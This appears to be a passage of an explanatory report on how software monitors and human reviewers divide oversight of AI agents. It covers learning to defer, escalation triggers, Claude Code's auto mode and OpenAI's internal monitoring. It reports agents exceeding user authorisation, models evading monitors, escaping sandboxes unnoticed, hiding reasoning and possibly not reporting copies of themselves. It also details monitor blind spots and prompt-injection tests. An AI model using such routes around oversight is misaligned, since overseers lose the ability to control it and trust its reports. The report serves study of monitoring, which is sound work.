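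*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposes learning to defer, in which the choice of cases to pass on depends partly on the person's accuracy and biases. For example, software that looks for melanoma may be poor at recognising a non-pigmented form. The reject option would send those cases to a doctor, but under learning to defer, the software should decide them itself if the doctor is even worse at them. Similarly, if a judge treats one group unfairly, a fairer model should pass the judge fewer of that group's cases.

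In one version of Madras and colleagues' method, the software decides alone when its score is below a lower threshold or above an upper one, and passes the cases in between to a person, much like the band in the worked example. They also proved that the reject option is a special case of learning to defer, in which the person's expected loss is the same for every case.

Mozannar and Sontag write the objective in a general form. Let x be what the software can see, y the right answer, h(x) the software's answer and e the expert's answer. The function r(x) equals 1 when the system defers and 0 when it doesn't. Training looks for the pair h and r that minimises

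L(h, r) = E[ ℓ(x, y, h(x)) · 1{r(x) = 0} + ℓ_exp(x, y, e) · 1{r(x) = 1} ].

Here ℓ is the loss from the software's answer, ℓ_exp is the loss from deferring, E is the average over cases, and 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. If all errors cost the same and asking is free, the best rule is to defer whenever

P(e = y | x) ≥ max_k P(y = k | x),

that is, when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the software's best guess. The railing company's problem fits the general form. The software's loss is 100 for a harmful action that it allows and 1 for a harmless one that it blocks, and the loss from deferring is 0.5 plus whatever the reviewer's mistakes cost.

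A more obvious method is to train the software alone, estimate how confident it and the expert each are, and give the case to whichever is more confident. Mozannar and Sontag show how this can fail when the software is too simple to learn everything. In their example, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases, and the software can only separate the possible answers with a straight line. If the software is trained alone, it tries to fit both groups and does badly on each. Training it together with the deferral rule lets it leave the larger group to the expert and learn the smaller one well. A company loses this advantage if it buys a monitor and only afterwards considers what its staff are good at.

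Recent research relaxes other assumptions. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) covers choosing among several experts and seeks guarantees for the limited families of models engineers can train. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system that must learn its deferral policy while it operates. In this setting, experts have queues, and their verdicts arrive late and only for the cases the system sent them.

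*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models an expert who warms up, peaks and then tires as cases accumulate, rather than one who is equally reliable all day. Each case sent to the expert adds to their fatigue, so the system has to save the expert for the cases where they help most. On four image datasets, this method beat earlier ones at every division of labour between software and expert. However, the experts were simulated using fatigue curves, and the curves came from the same family in training and testing.

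*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes a system that tracks the expert's recent record of right and wrong answers. The paper cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose rate of correctly clearing healthy patients fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. Most of the experts in the paper's own tests were simulated, but the researchers also replayed the real answers of three people who had labelled images. For these three, the new method improved accuracy over ordinary learning to defer by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the smallest gain could be chance. In the simulations, most of the benefit came from knowing how the person's accuracy usually changes over a session. Withholding all feedback lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points.

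The software learns whether the expert was right only on cases that it deferred, which is a problem for any system that divides the work. If it stops deferring to a tired reviewer, it can't detect that they have recovered, so Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally to check. They also warn that withholding cases from a tired reviewer reduces human oversight, which is dangerous if the software is wrong as well.

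### A payments system with two levels of reviewer

*Neutralizing Structural Inequality in the Nigerian FinTech Sector* (Said, 2026) applies many of these ideas to fraud checks on mobile payments. In much of Nigeria, shopkeepers with payment terminals serve as bank branches. Rural connections often drop, so payments time out and people retry them. Fraud software may then wrongly flag the retries as an attack.

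In Said's design, software decides routine urban payments alone. If it is uncertain about a rural payment, it first asks for more evidence, such as a one-time password or a fingerprint, and sends the case to an analyst if doubt remains. Payments from new or blacklisted accounts go straight to a senior supervisor, and the software refuses them if the supervisor's queue is full. Asking for evidence is a sensible fourth option besides allowing, blocking and reviewing. For the railing company's doubtful invoice, a call to the supplier's old phone number would probably resolve the doubt.

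The analyst may review up to 15% of payments and the supervisor 2%. As the analyst nears the limit, a shadow price rises and the software decides more of the uncertain urban cases itself. Rural cases are exempt from this rationing. The software also sends the analyst a random 5% of urban cases to keep them in practice with ordinary payments. The software decides alone only when its confidence is above 90%, because Said assumes that a missed fraud costs ten times as much as a review.

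| | Software alone | With the two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | 97.19% | 99.07% |
| **Share of fraud caught** | 66.39% | 91.18% |
| **Accuracy on rural payments** | 78.52% | 96.30% |
| **Gap between rural and other payments** | 19.43 points | 2.88 points |
| **Average wait, rural** | none | 15 minutes |
| **Average wait, urban** | none | 2.6 minutes |

The software handled 92.8% of the 25,000 test payments, the analyst 6.7% and the supervisor 0.5%. These results show little more than that the parts can work together in a program. The payments came from a simulator, which Said altered to add rural customers and raise the fraud rate to 8.21%. Said also simulated the reviewers, modelling the analyst as highly accurate on rural cases and the supervisor as an oracle, so sending rural cases to the analyst was bound to help. Both reviewers stayed well below their limits, so the study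 barely tested the rationing.

The numbers also don't fit the study's purpose well. If the test payments had the same fraud rate as the whole sample, the software alone made about 700 errors, missing about 690 frauds and wrongly blocking only a dozen or so honest payments. Mistaking bad connections for fraud would therefore explain very little of the rural gap. With the reviewers, wrong blocks would have risen to about fifty.

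### Comparing the triggers

Few companies know A, B, m and f for each kind of action, so they use triggers that are easier to measure. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent escalate if its estimated chance of success is below a threshold, the action is on a list of irreversible ones, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece in The Business Times by Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB, lists customer impact, value at risk, reversibility and uncertainty as triggers. Pan also cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70–75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent. His company has an interest in wider use of agents, but if the figure is even roughly right, the cost of review is substantial.

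The common triggers would treat the railing company's three events quite differently:

| Trigger | Reorder of forty cylinders | Payment to new bank details | Switch of oxygen supplier | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low confidence** | No | Probably | No | Misses confident errors |
| **Severity (the sum at stake)** | No | If the invoice is large | No, if each order is small | Counts only harm that someone has priced |
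| **Irreversibility** | Yes, if all purchases count | Yes | Yes, if all purchases count | Flags too much routine work |
| **Novelty** | No | Yes | Only if the supplier is new | Misses harm that looks familiar |
| **Fixed list** | No | If listed | Only if the list covers outsiders who depend on the company | Covers only what someone foresaw |
| **The agent's own request** | Rarely | Depends on the model | Only if the agent knows about the clinic | Changes with the model and the prompt |
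| **Random sampling** | By chance | By chance | By chance | Rarely catches any particular case |

Severity and irreversibility are both proxies for A, the harm from a wrongly allowed action. An irreversible mistake does more harm because nobody can correct it later, so reviewing the action afterwards is no substitute for reviewing it beforehand. Irreversibility is hard to define, however. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* counts sending an email and making a purchase as irreversible, and these are almost everything a purchasing agent does. Irreversibility is a practical trigger for human review only if the company narrows it to actions that would be expensive to undo.

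When a case is unlike anything the monitor has seen, its estimate of p may be worthless, which is why Said sends new accounts to the supervisor. A fixed list of cases that always go to a person doesn't depend on the estimate. Such lists are crude, but staff can read them, an auditor can check them, and a persuasive message from a fraudster won't change them. Few methods work better for payments to unknown accounts.

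In most designs, any one trigger is enough to send a case to a person, so adding triggers quickly fills the queue. Three independent triggers that each flag 2% of harmless actions together flag nearly 6%. In the earlier example, that raises the number of false alarms from 199 a day to about 585.

One reason to let an agent decide when to ask for help is that it may know things no outside monitor sees. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight language models make this decision. The models predicted human decisions about hotel bookings, loans, toxic comments and films, and then either acted on the prediction or escalated. The researchers told them how accurate a simple statistical rule was in similar cases, and estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. This was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano, while two other models escalated more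 than half the time at any accuracy. Size and model family did not predict the result. Upgrading an agent's model could therefore double the review queue or nearly empty it, even if nobody changes the routing rule.

The models escalated 68–100% of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. This is mildly encouraging, but every scenario stated that people would die, so the scenarios did not test whether a model can recognise a dilemma that nobody has pointed out.

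### When the monitor is confidently wrong

Every version of the rule depends on the monitor's estimate of p, and a confidence trigger depends on nothing else. Suppose the monitor rates 1,000 actions as 0.2% likely to be harmful when the true figure is 2%. It allows them all, and the company loses about 2,000 at the original costs, whereas reviewing them all would have cost about 950. No confidence threshold will reveal the mistake, because the threshold relies on the same wrong estimate. If the monitor instead sends reviewers the wrong cases, it wastes some of their time, but they will notice the error.

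Such errors are common. Without the hint about accuracy, the models in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's study overestimated themselves in 66% of the combinations of model and type of case. The error rate also depends on how the model is asked to respond. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain scenarios when it answered in words, in 27% when it could abstain, and in 80% when it gave a numerical score, the format that routing software can use most easily. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces part of the problem to a small set of components inside the models that raise stated confidence whether or not the answer is correct.

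The choice of trigger can have a large effect on costs. Bachar, Levi and colleagues, most of whom work for the content-moderation vendor Zefr, compared several triggers on moderation tasks in *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026). When GPT-4o mini, an older model, judged English texts, accepting all its answers cost $127 in errors. Escalating the answers to which it gave a low probability cost $138, because people spent so much time confirming correct answers. A separate model, trained on several signals to predict when GPT-4o mini would be wrong, brought the cost down to $38. When another model judged videos, never escalating cost $42, slightly less than using the vendor's own trained predictor ($45) and much less than escalating low-probability answers ($80).

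In calculating these figures, Bachar and colleagues assumed that a review costs 64% as much as an error, which makes escalation hard to justify, and that reviewers always correct the errors they see. Still, the comparison shows that a confidence trigger can be worse than no trigger, so a company has to test its own trigger before relying on it.

Training helps with only part of this, because it is easy to teach a model to compare the costs of acting and escalating but hard to get it to estimate p, its likely accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained one model to make the comparison, and it chose correctly almost every time when the prompt stated p. When they removed that figure, the model made one up, usually too high, and correct choices fell to about 84%.

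Only random sampling tests the monitor's estimate without depending on it. In the example of the 1,000 misjudged actions, a reviewer who opened 100 at random would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one of the twenty harmful ones. Sampling won't protect the company from the harmful actions the reviewer doesn't open, but it can show that the monitor needs repair.

### Why a moral cost is hard to enter as a number

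To apply the cost rule to the oxygen contract, the company must assign a number to the harm of leaving the clinic without deliveries. Suppose the switch has a 1% chance of being seriously wrong and the other costs are unchanged. If the company sets the harm at 10, the system allows the switch. At 100 it asks the manager, and at 1,000 it blocks the switch without asking anyone. The manager sees the case only if the number is between about 69 and 220. Reasonable people could easily differ by more than that, so whoever picks the number largely settles the dilemma before it can reach the manager.

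Companies also tend to count only the harm to themselves. Bachar and colleagues estimated the cost of an error from the business a moderation firm loses when dissatisfied customers leave. This is a reasonable measure for the firm, but it ignores the person who sees the harmful post unless their displeasure eventually reaches a paying customer. By this measure, the clinic's loss would be close to zero, since it can hardly take its business elsewhere.

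The probability that the switch was wrong is no easier to estimate. Nothing that happens to the clinic will show whether it was wrong, whereas the company will eventually find out whether the invoice's bank details were false. The company therefore can't check an estimate of 1% for the switch, and it has no correct answers to use as training data for learning to defer.

A company can instead leave the price out and write the moral concern into the routing rule. Said exempts rural payments from rationing, on the view that the people who use them shouldn't suffer for their poor connections. In another approach, by Bachar and colleagues, the monitor can report that the evidence is unclear or that the policy doesn't cover the case, and gaps in the policy prompt the company to revise its guidelines. For the railing company, the rule could again be to ask the manager before ending an arrangement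 that an outsider relies on. If twenty such cases came up in a year, reviewing them would cost about as much as ten wrongly blocked orders.

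## What do automated monitors catch, and what do they miss?

A reviewer will rarely see a case that the monitor missed, unless a fixed list or a random sample happens to include it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, uses "monitorability" to mean how well someone can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

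### What a monitor reads, and when it runs

The simplest monitor judges one action at a time. For the railing company's doubtful invoice, it would read only an account number and a sum. A monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions would also read the message announcing the new bank details. Some monitors also read the agent's "chain of thought", the intermediate steps that many language models write out before they act. An agent might write there that the account is not on the approved list but the invoice is overdue.

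A monitor is also most likely to find information about the clinic in the purchasing agent's written reasoning. If the agent wrote that the clinic's gas comes on the same truck and then recommended the switch anyway, a monitor could flag that sentence. The reasoning would not help if the agent never considered the clinic.

Monitors, like human reviewers, can check an action before or after it happens. A monitor that checks beforehand, like the one in Claude Code's auto mode, has to be quick and cheap to run. One that checks afterwards, like the one OpenAI uses on its internal coding agents, can use a stronger model and read a longer record.

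### How auto mode checks an action

Claude Code originally asked users to approve each command and file change. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Auto mode gives most of these decisions to software. It has since become the default mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

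An action can go through three stages:

1. Fixed rules let through actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files. They also let through edits to files inside the project, because programmers can review those with version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file.
2. Almost everything else, including system commands, web requests and the launching of further agents, goes to a fast filter. This is a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time of the post) that answers only yes or no, with instructions to err towards blocking.
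3. If the filter flags the action, the same model reads the same material again and reasons in writing before it decides. It applies more than twenty rules against such things as destroying data, sending it outside or weakening security, and then considers exceptions and whether the user authorised the action.

When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code stops and goes back to asking the user. If there is no user to ask, it ends the process. Unless the agent chooses to ask the user, a person becomes involved only after repeated blocks. The monitor's uncertainty does not trigger a review, and an action that it wrongly allows does not count towards either limit.

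The monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic strips out the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the monitor to a bad decision. It also strips out the results of earlier actions, because these may contain hostile text from a web page or file. In Anthropic's tests, including this material made the monitor worse at catching actions that went too far. But without this material, when an agent tries to cancel a particular computing job, for example, the monitor's input doesn't show whether the agent found the job's number in the system or invented it.

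### Nine misses out of fifty-two

Anthropic tested these checks on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and reported false alarms on 0.4% of them, or about forty actions. It also tested them on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised while trying to help. The checks missed 17% of these, or about nine actions. Because there were so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is wide, from roughly 9% to 30%.

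Auto mode blocks an action only if both a fast filter and a slower check flag it, so the slower check can reduce false alarms but not misses. The fast filter alone had a false alarm rate of 8.5% and a miss rate of 6.6%. The slower check removed about 95% of the false alarms, but it also let through about a ninth of the overeager actions that the filter had correctly flagged.

The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The test therefore couldn't include harmful actions that nobody noticed, and those might be harder for a monitor to catch too.

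In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the monitor's instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

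Consent is the wrong test for the oxygen contract, because the person who might object is at the clinic, and the clinic gave the agent no instructions. If the purchasing manager told the agent to find the cheapest qualified supplier, switching suppliers is authorised, and a monitor that applied these criteria perfectly would let it through.

Anthropic published further tests in August 2026 in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. In one, auto mode stopped far more planted dangerous commands than paid human testers did. In another, the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The monitor missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings. Part of the improvement was on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, so memorisation probably doesn't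 explain all of it. But Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate on real work.

A third test covered prompt injection. None of 720 attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded on average when the models ran without permission checks, so the monitor had almost nothing left to catch. Automatic review made a clearer difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its own coding tool, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with review.

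Customers' figures are harder to interpret. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article published by Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and calls this evidence that the monitor is useful. That may be right, but with a false alarm rate of 0.4% per action, a session of 26 actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm even if the agent does nothing wrong.

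### Two independent tests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests written so that permission was ambiguous. The requests were to delete old files or code branches, cancel computing jobs or restart services. A typical one was to cancel "my stale job" for a certain ticket, on a system that also held similar jobs the agent was not meant to touch. A fixed rule determined which targets the user had authorised.

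The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, of which 142 went beyond the user's permission. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% interval 73.8–87.4%). It also blocked 22 of the 111 authorised actions, a false alarm rate of 19.8%.

Fifty-one of the misses were file edits inside the project, which auto mode exempts from checking. Ji and colleagues consider this their most important finding, because editing a project file can sometimes have the same effect as a command that the monitor would have checked. But the exemption explains only part of the headline figure. Among the actions it did check, the monitor missed 64 of the 91 it should have blocked (70.3%) and blocked nearly a third of the authorised ones.

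Requests to delete stored files produced 84 of the 142 unauthorised actions, and auto mode missed 78 of those 84. Excluding these requests would lower the overall miss rate to 64%. That is still poor, but the drop shows how much the overall rate depends on the choice of tasks.

The monitor was also more likely to block an action with many targets than a precise one with a single wrong target, although Ji and colleagues caution that the mix of tasks explains part of this. It can do little to check a precise action, because it doesn't receive the results that would show who owns the job. A monitor with the same limits at the railing company might stop a batch of fifty payments but allow one payment of ordinary size to the wrong account.

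The test used one model, one run per request and simulated systems. Another language model labelled the actions, and a person who checked fifty of the labels agreed with forty-four. With auto mode on, the agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely, compared with 29.7% without it. That difference of about four tasks could easily be due to chance.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) counted how many tasks ended in harm on two benchmarks. The first has 682 coding tasks in which careless work causes specific damage, such as leaking a password. With auto mode, 14.8% of these tasks ended in harm. The second has 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites files, and 62.7% of these ended in harm with auto mode. Without any approval step, the same agent caused harm in 19.7% of tasks on the first benchmark and 71.6% on the second,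 but it ran inside different software, so auto mode may not account for the whole difference.

Wu and colleagues ran the monitor from Anthropic's auto mode on an OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, rather than on the model Anthropic's customers use. They also compared it with their own rival system, Caper, which runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace, gives a language model a short report of what changed, and then keeps or reverses the result. When they replaced Claude Code's built-in monitor with Caper and kept the same models, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0% on the first benchmark and from 62.7% to 6.9% on the second.

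A stricter monitor would not have achieved the same thing, because a monitor that reads only the command can't tell a dangerous task from a harmless one that uses the same command. Each of the 102 dangerous tasks had a harmless twin with the same request and command, differing only in the code inside the tool. Without the report, Caper's own approving model blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. With the report, it blocked 1.0% of them and stopped the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks.

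Caper works better for file operations than for purchases. Running a command in a sealed copy can show which files the command deletes, but a payment or email that leaves the copy can't be recalled, so a trial run has to block or simulate its connections to outside systems.

### Why the figures are so far apart

| Test | Cases | What the figure counts | Result for auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, March** | 52 real overeager actions that somebody noticed | Harmful actions allowed | 17% |
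| **Anthropic, March** | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Harmful actions allowed | 5.7% |
| **Anthropic with Apollo, August** | Synthetic attacks in real coding records | Attacks missed | 12%, then 7% after changes |
| **Ji and colleagues** | 142 unauthorised actions in ambiguous tasks | Harmful actions allowed, including exempt edits | 81.0% |
| **Ji and colleagues** | The 91 of those actions that the monitor checked | Harmful actions allowed | 70.3% |
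| **Wu and colleagues** | 682 coding tasks with a hidden hazard | Tasks that ended in harm | 14.8% |
| **Wu and colleagues** | 102 tasks with damage hidden inside a tool | Tasks that ended in harm | 62.7% |

The choice of cases probably has the largest effect on the measured miss rate. If nine-tenths of a company's harmful actions resembled Anthropic's synthetic data leaks and one-tenth resembled the ambiguous actions that Ji and colleagues tested, the monitor would miss about 12% of them overall. With the proportions reversed, the same monitor would miss 64%. Ji and colleagues say their figure is not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets close together.

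How a study defines harm affects its figure too. Ji and colleagues count any action outside the user's exact permission, even if the damage would be slight. Wu and colleagues count damage at the end of a task, so their figure also depends on how often the agent attempts something harmful. Their 14.8% is close to Anthropic's 17% only by coincidence.

A miss rate can also exclude exempt actions. A vendor that counts only the actions its monitor checks will report a lower rate than a customer who counts everything the agent did. The railing company should count everything, since it loses the same money when a payment goes through an unchecked route. It would also have to build its own test from payments, orders and contracts, because none of these figures comes from a purchasing system.

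### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that it monitored 99.9% of the coding work its agents did inside the company. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI's most capable model at the time. It read everything the agent had read, done and written in its reasoning. People reviewed the more serious alerts within 30 minutes.

The system had covered tens of millions of sessions in five months, according to the trade publication SecurityBrief New Zealand. About 1,000 sessions produced moderate alerts, many of them from OpenAI staff testing the system. No real session reached the highest level, which is reserved for cases such as coherent scheming by the agent. The moderate alerts averaged about seven a day, few enough for people to read each one carefully.

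These figures show that the monitor reads nearly everything and raises very few alerts, but they include neither a miss rate nor a false alarm rate. So few alerts could mean that the agents rarely misbehave or that the monitor misses most of their misbehavior.

OpenAI's strongest evidence is that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others. But employees report only what they notice. Suppose, with invented figures, that agents misbehave conspicuously in 100 sessions and subtly in 900, and that employees report 40 of the conspicuous cases. A monitor that catches every conspicuous case and no subtle ones would flag all 40 reported cases and find 60 more, but still miss 90% of the misbehavior. To estimate the monitor's actual miss rate, OpenAI would have to plant known violations, as Apollo did for Anthropic, or have people review a sample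 of sessions the monitor had not flagged.

The checks also happen after the agent has acted, which is too late if it has published a password. SecurityBrief New Zealand notes that a faster system could eventually check actions before they happen.

### Monitors with the same blind spots

OpenAI used one of its own models to monitor agents built on similar models, and the first version of auto mode could have Claude Sonnet 4.6 checking Claude Sonnet 4.6. If the monitor and the agent learned from much the same material, the monitor may miss a mistake for the same reason the agent made it. More troublingly, a model with goals of its own might choose not to report a copy of itself. OpenAI says it has found no scheming of this kind in its internal use, but the evidence comes partly from these same monitors.

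A second monitor helps only so far as it fails on different cases. If each of two monitors misses a share m of harmful actions, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m).

Suppose each of two monitors has a miss rate m of 10%, and an alarm from either is enough. Together they would miss 1% if their misses are uncorrelated, 5.5% at a correlation of 0.5, and 10% if their blind spots are identical, which is no better than one monitor. This is why it makes sense for OpenAI to run several monitors, including older models, over the same session, though older models from the same company may not differ much from newer ones.

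Evidence on real models is thin. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine *Exame*, describes a security simulation in which AISI had OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra check records of violations by the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of them, and 51% when it also received the agent's full reasoning. AISI warns that models from one family may have similar blind spots, but the article gives no figure for a monitor from another family on the same records, so the result doesn't establish this. OpenAI didn't publish the number of records or explain why the monitor did worse with the full reasoning. It had also temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning, which AISI said made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

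A plausible explanation is that the reasoning contained persuasive excuses, which Anthropic feared when it stripped the agent's explanations from auto mode. Yet *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study of how well monitors can use written reasoning, found that reading the reasoning worked better in practical settings than reading actions alone. Reasoning helps a monitor when it states an intention, but may mislead the monitor when it defends a decision. A cautious design could judge the actions first and the reasoning separately, and raise an alarm if either looks bad. This would catch more harm but also raise more false alarms.

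### Harm spread over many steps or agents

A monitor that judges one action at a time is likely to miss harm that no single action causes. In the railing company, one agent might let the old oxygen contract lapse while another places monthly orders with the rival, each below $5,000. Each agent's record would look ordinary, and only somebody who read both would know that the company had changed suppliers.

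Auto mode has some protection against this, because its monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's earlier actions along with the latest one. When an agent delegates work to another, the monitor also checks the assignment, since the second agent would treat the instruction as if a user had given it. The monitor can refuse the assignment. When the work comes back, it reviews everything the second agent did, but by then the actions have happened, and it only adds a warning.

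Little is known about how well monitors catch harm that is spread across many small actions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that neither of their benchmarks includes an attacker who splits a harmful change across commands that each look benign. Ji and colleagues judged each action separately, and Anthropic's 52 cases were also single actions. Even if all the miss rates in the table are accurate, they may not cover this kind of harm.

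A monitor could miss less by reading more of the record, but that takes more time and money, and Anthropic suspects that a shorter record worked better in its tests partly because it was easier to follow. Ordinary software can help with checks that someone can specify in advance. For example, the company could add up each supplier's orders over a month and apply the $5,000 limit to the total, which would alert the manager to the new oxygen supplier without a language model.

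### Reasoning that is harder to read

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a July 2025 position paper whose contributors included researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and AISI, described readable reasoning as a useful but possibly fragile opportunity for oversight. Models' written reasoning was already an incomplete record. In an April 2025 Anthropic experiment, described by Exame, researchers slipped models hints about the answers to test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases when it used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

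OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When researchers instructed it to evade OpenAI's internal monitors, it sometimes succeeded. The tests were mostly adversarial, so they show what Astra can do when instructed but not how often it would do so unprompted. OpenAI found no evidence of hidden messages within ordinary-looking reasoning.

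OpenAI also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra may well have behaved better, as other OpenAI tests suggest, but flags also fall when a monitor misses more misbehaviour. If the miss rate had risen from 20% to 60%, flags would have halved with no change in behaviour. A company that tracks its agents' safety by counting alerts has the same problem whenever it changes models.

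AISI reached a similar conclusion about the trend from its own tests of models before release. In its December technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. One result, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), is that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A model that can do this much unwritten work could also plan more of an action without leaving anything for a monitor to read.

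In another AISI test, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what an agent can reach, while a monitor read only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a version with its safeguards turned off. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. It also depends on both escaping and going unnoticed, so a model that was only better at escaping would raise it. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. This is mildly reassuring about long plans, though complicated actions differ from a series of harmless-looking ones.

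According to an OpenAI study described in the Russian business magazine Инк, models' reasoning is becoming less readable partly because of developers' choices about design, training methods and savings on computing, as well as because models are more capable. A smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that writes little, and it is easier to monitor, but it costs more to run. In the study, models with more control over their reasoning were not always better at evading monitors, so loss of readability is an indirect sign of risk.

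Competition may push developers towards cheaper designs whose reasoning is harder to read. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's "looped" design, which lets the model do more of its processing internally before it writes anything. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning. Without such a standard, a customer like the railing company can do little except prefer models whose reasoning it can inspect.

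## Are people better judges of ethical dilemmas, and can a machine spot one?

Plans for divided oversight usually leave ethical dilemmas to people, for up to three reasons. People may judge dilemmas more accurately than software does. Their judgement may be more legitimate, meaning that those affected have better reason to accept it. And somebody has to answer for the decision. A company can accept one of these claims and reject another. The railing company, for example, might concede that a language model reasons better than its purchasing manager about the clinic's oxygen, and still want the manager to decide. Whatever the company's reason, the manager can judge only the cases that arrive, so some part of the system has to detect that a cheaper gas contract raises a moral question.

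### What "accurate" could mean

Even if a dilemma such as the oxygen contract has a right answer, nobody can look it up. Researchers therefore score a moral judgement by comparing it with other people's judgements, and the score depends on whose judgements they choose.

*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program for medical ethics. A professional ethicist trained it on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. For each possible response, she rated how strongly four duties applied (respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just), and then marked the response she thought right. The program derived a rule that reproduced all her answers and applied it to new cases. Because it needed one definite answer per case, it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. Such a program could predict its trainer's answers perfectly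 and still be wrong according to another ethicist. Finding a better trainer wouldn't help much, since medical ethicists disagree about general principles and whole frameworks as well as about cases.

Some of a judge's errors can be detected without knowing the right answers. If a judge says yes both when asked "do you approve?" of the switch and when asked "do you oppose?" it, one of the answers must be wrong. A judge that contradicts itself on a share c of such pairs therefore gets at least c/2 of its answers wrong. The true error rate may be higher, because a judge can be consistent and still wrong, for example by always siding with the lower price.

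### Advice that readers prefer to an ethicist's

Danica Dillion and colleagues had 900 online raters compare advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the newspaper column *The Ethicist*. The raters found the model's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, as Scientific American reported before the study appeared in a journal in 2025. Maximilian Maier, a psychologist quoted in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), said the difference was slight.

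In an earlier study, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni and colleagues, 2024), raters preferred GPT-4's moral explanations to people's, although they could usually tell which were the machine's. The human explanations came from university undergraduates, who are a weaker comparison than Appiah. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference to the model's writing style.

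Style is a serious problem for any study of this kind because the raters see only the text. The ratings show that a model can explain a moral view in a way that readers find at least as acceptable as an expert's once somebody has described the problem to it, but not that it would reach the same view if somebody described the problem differently.

### The same dilemma in different words

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 285 Americans and four language models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) 13 moral dilemmas and nine conflicts between self-interest and the common good. The models were more altruistic than the people. In the dilemmas, they also favoured inaction more strongly than the people did.

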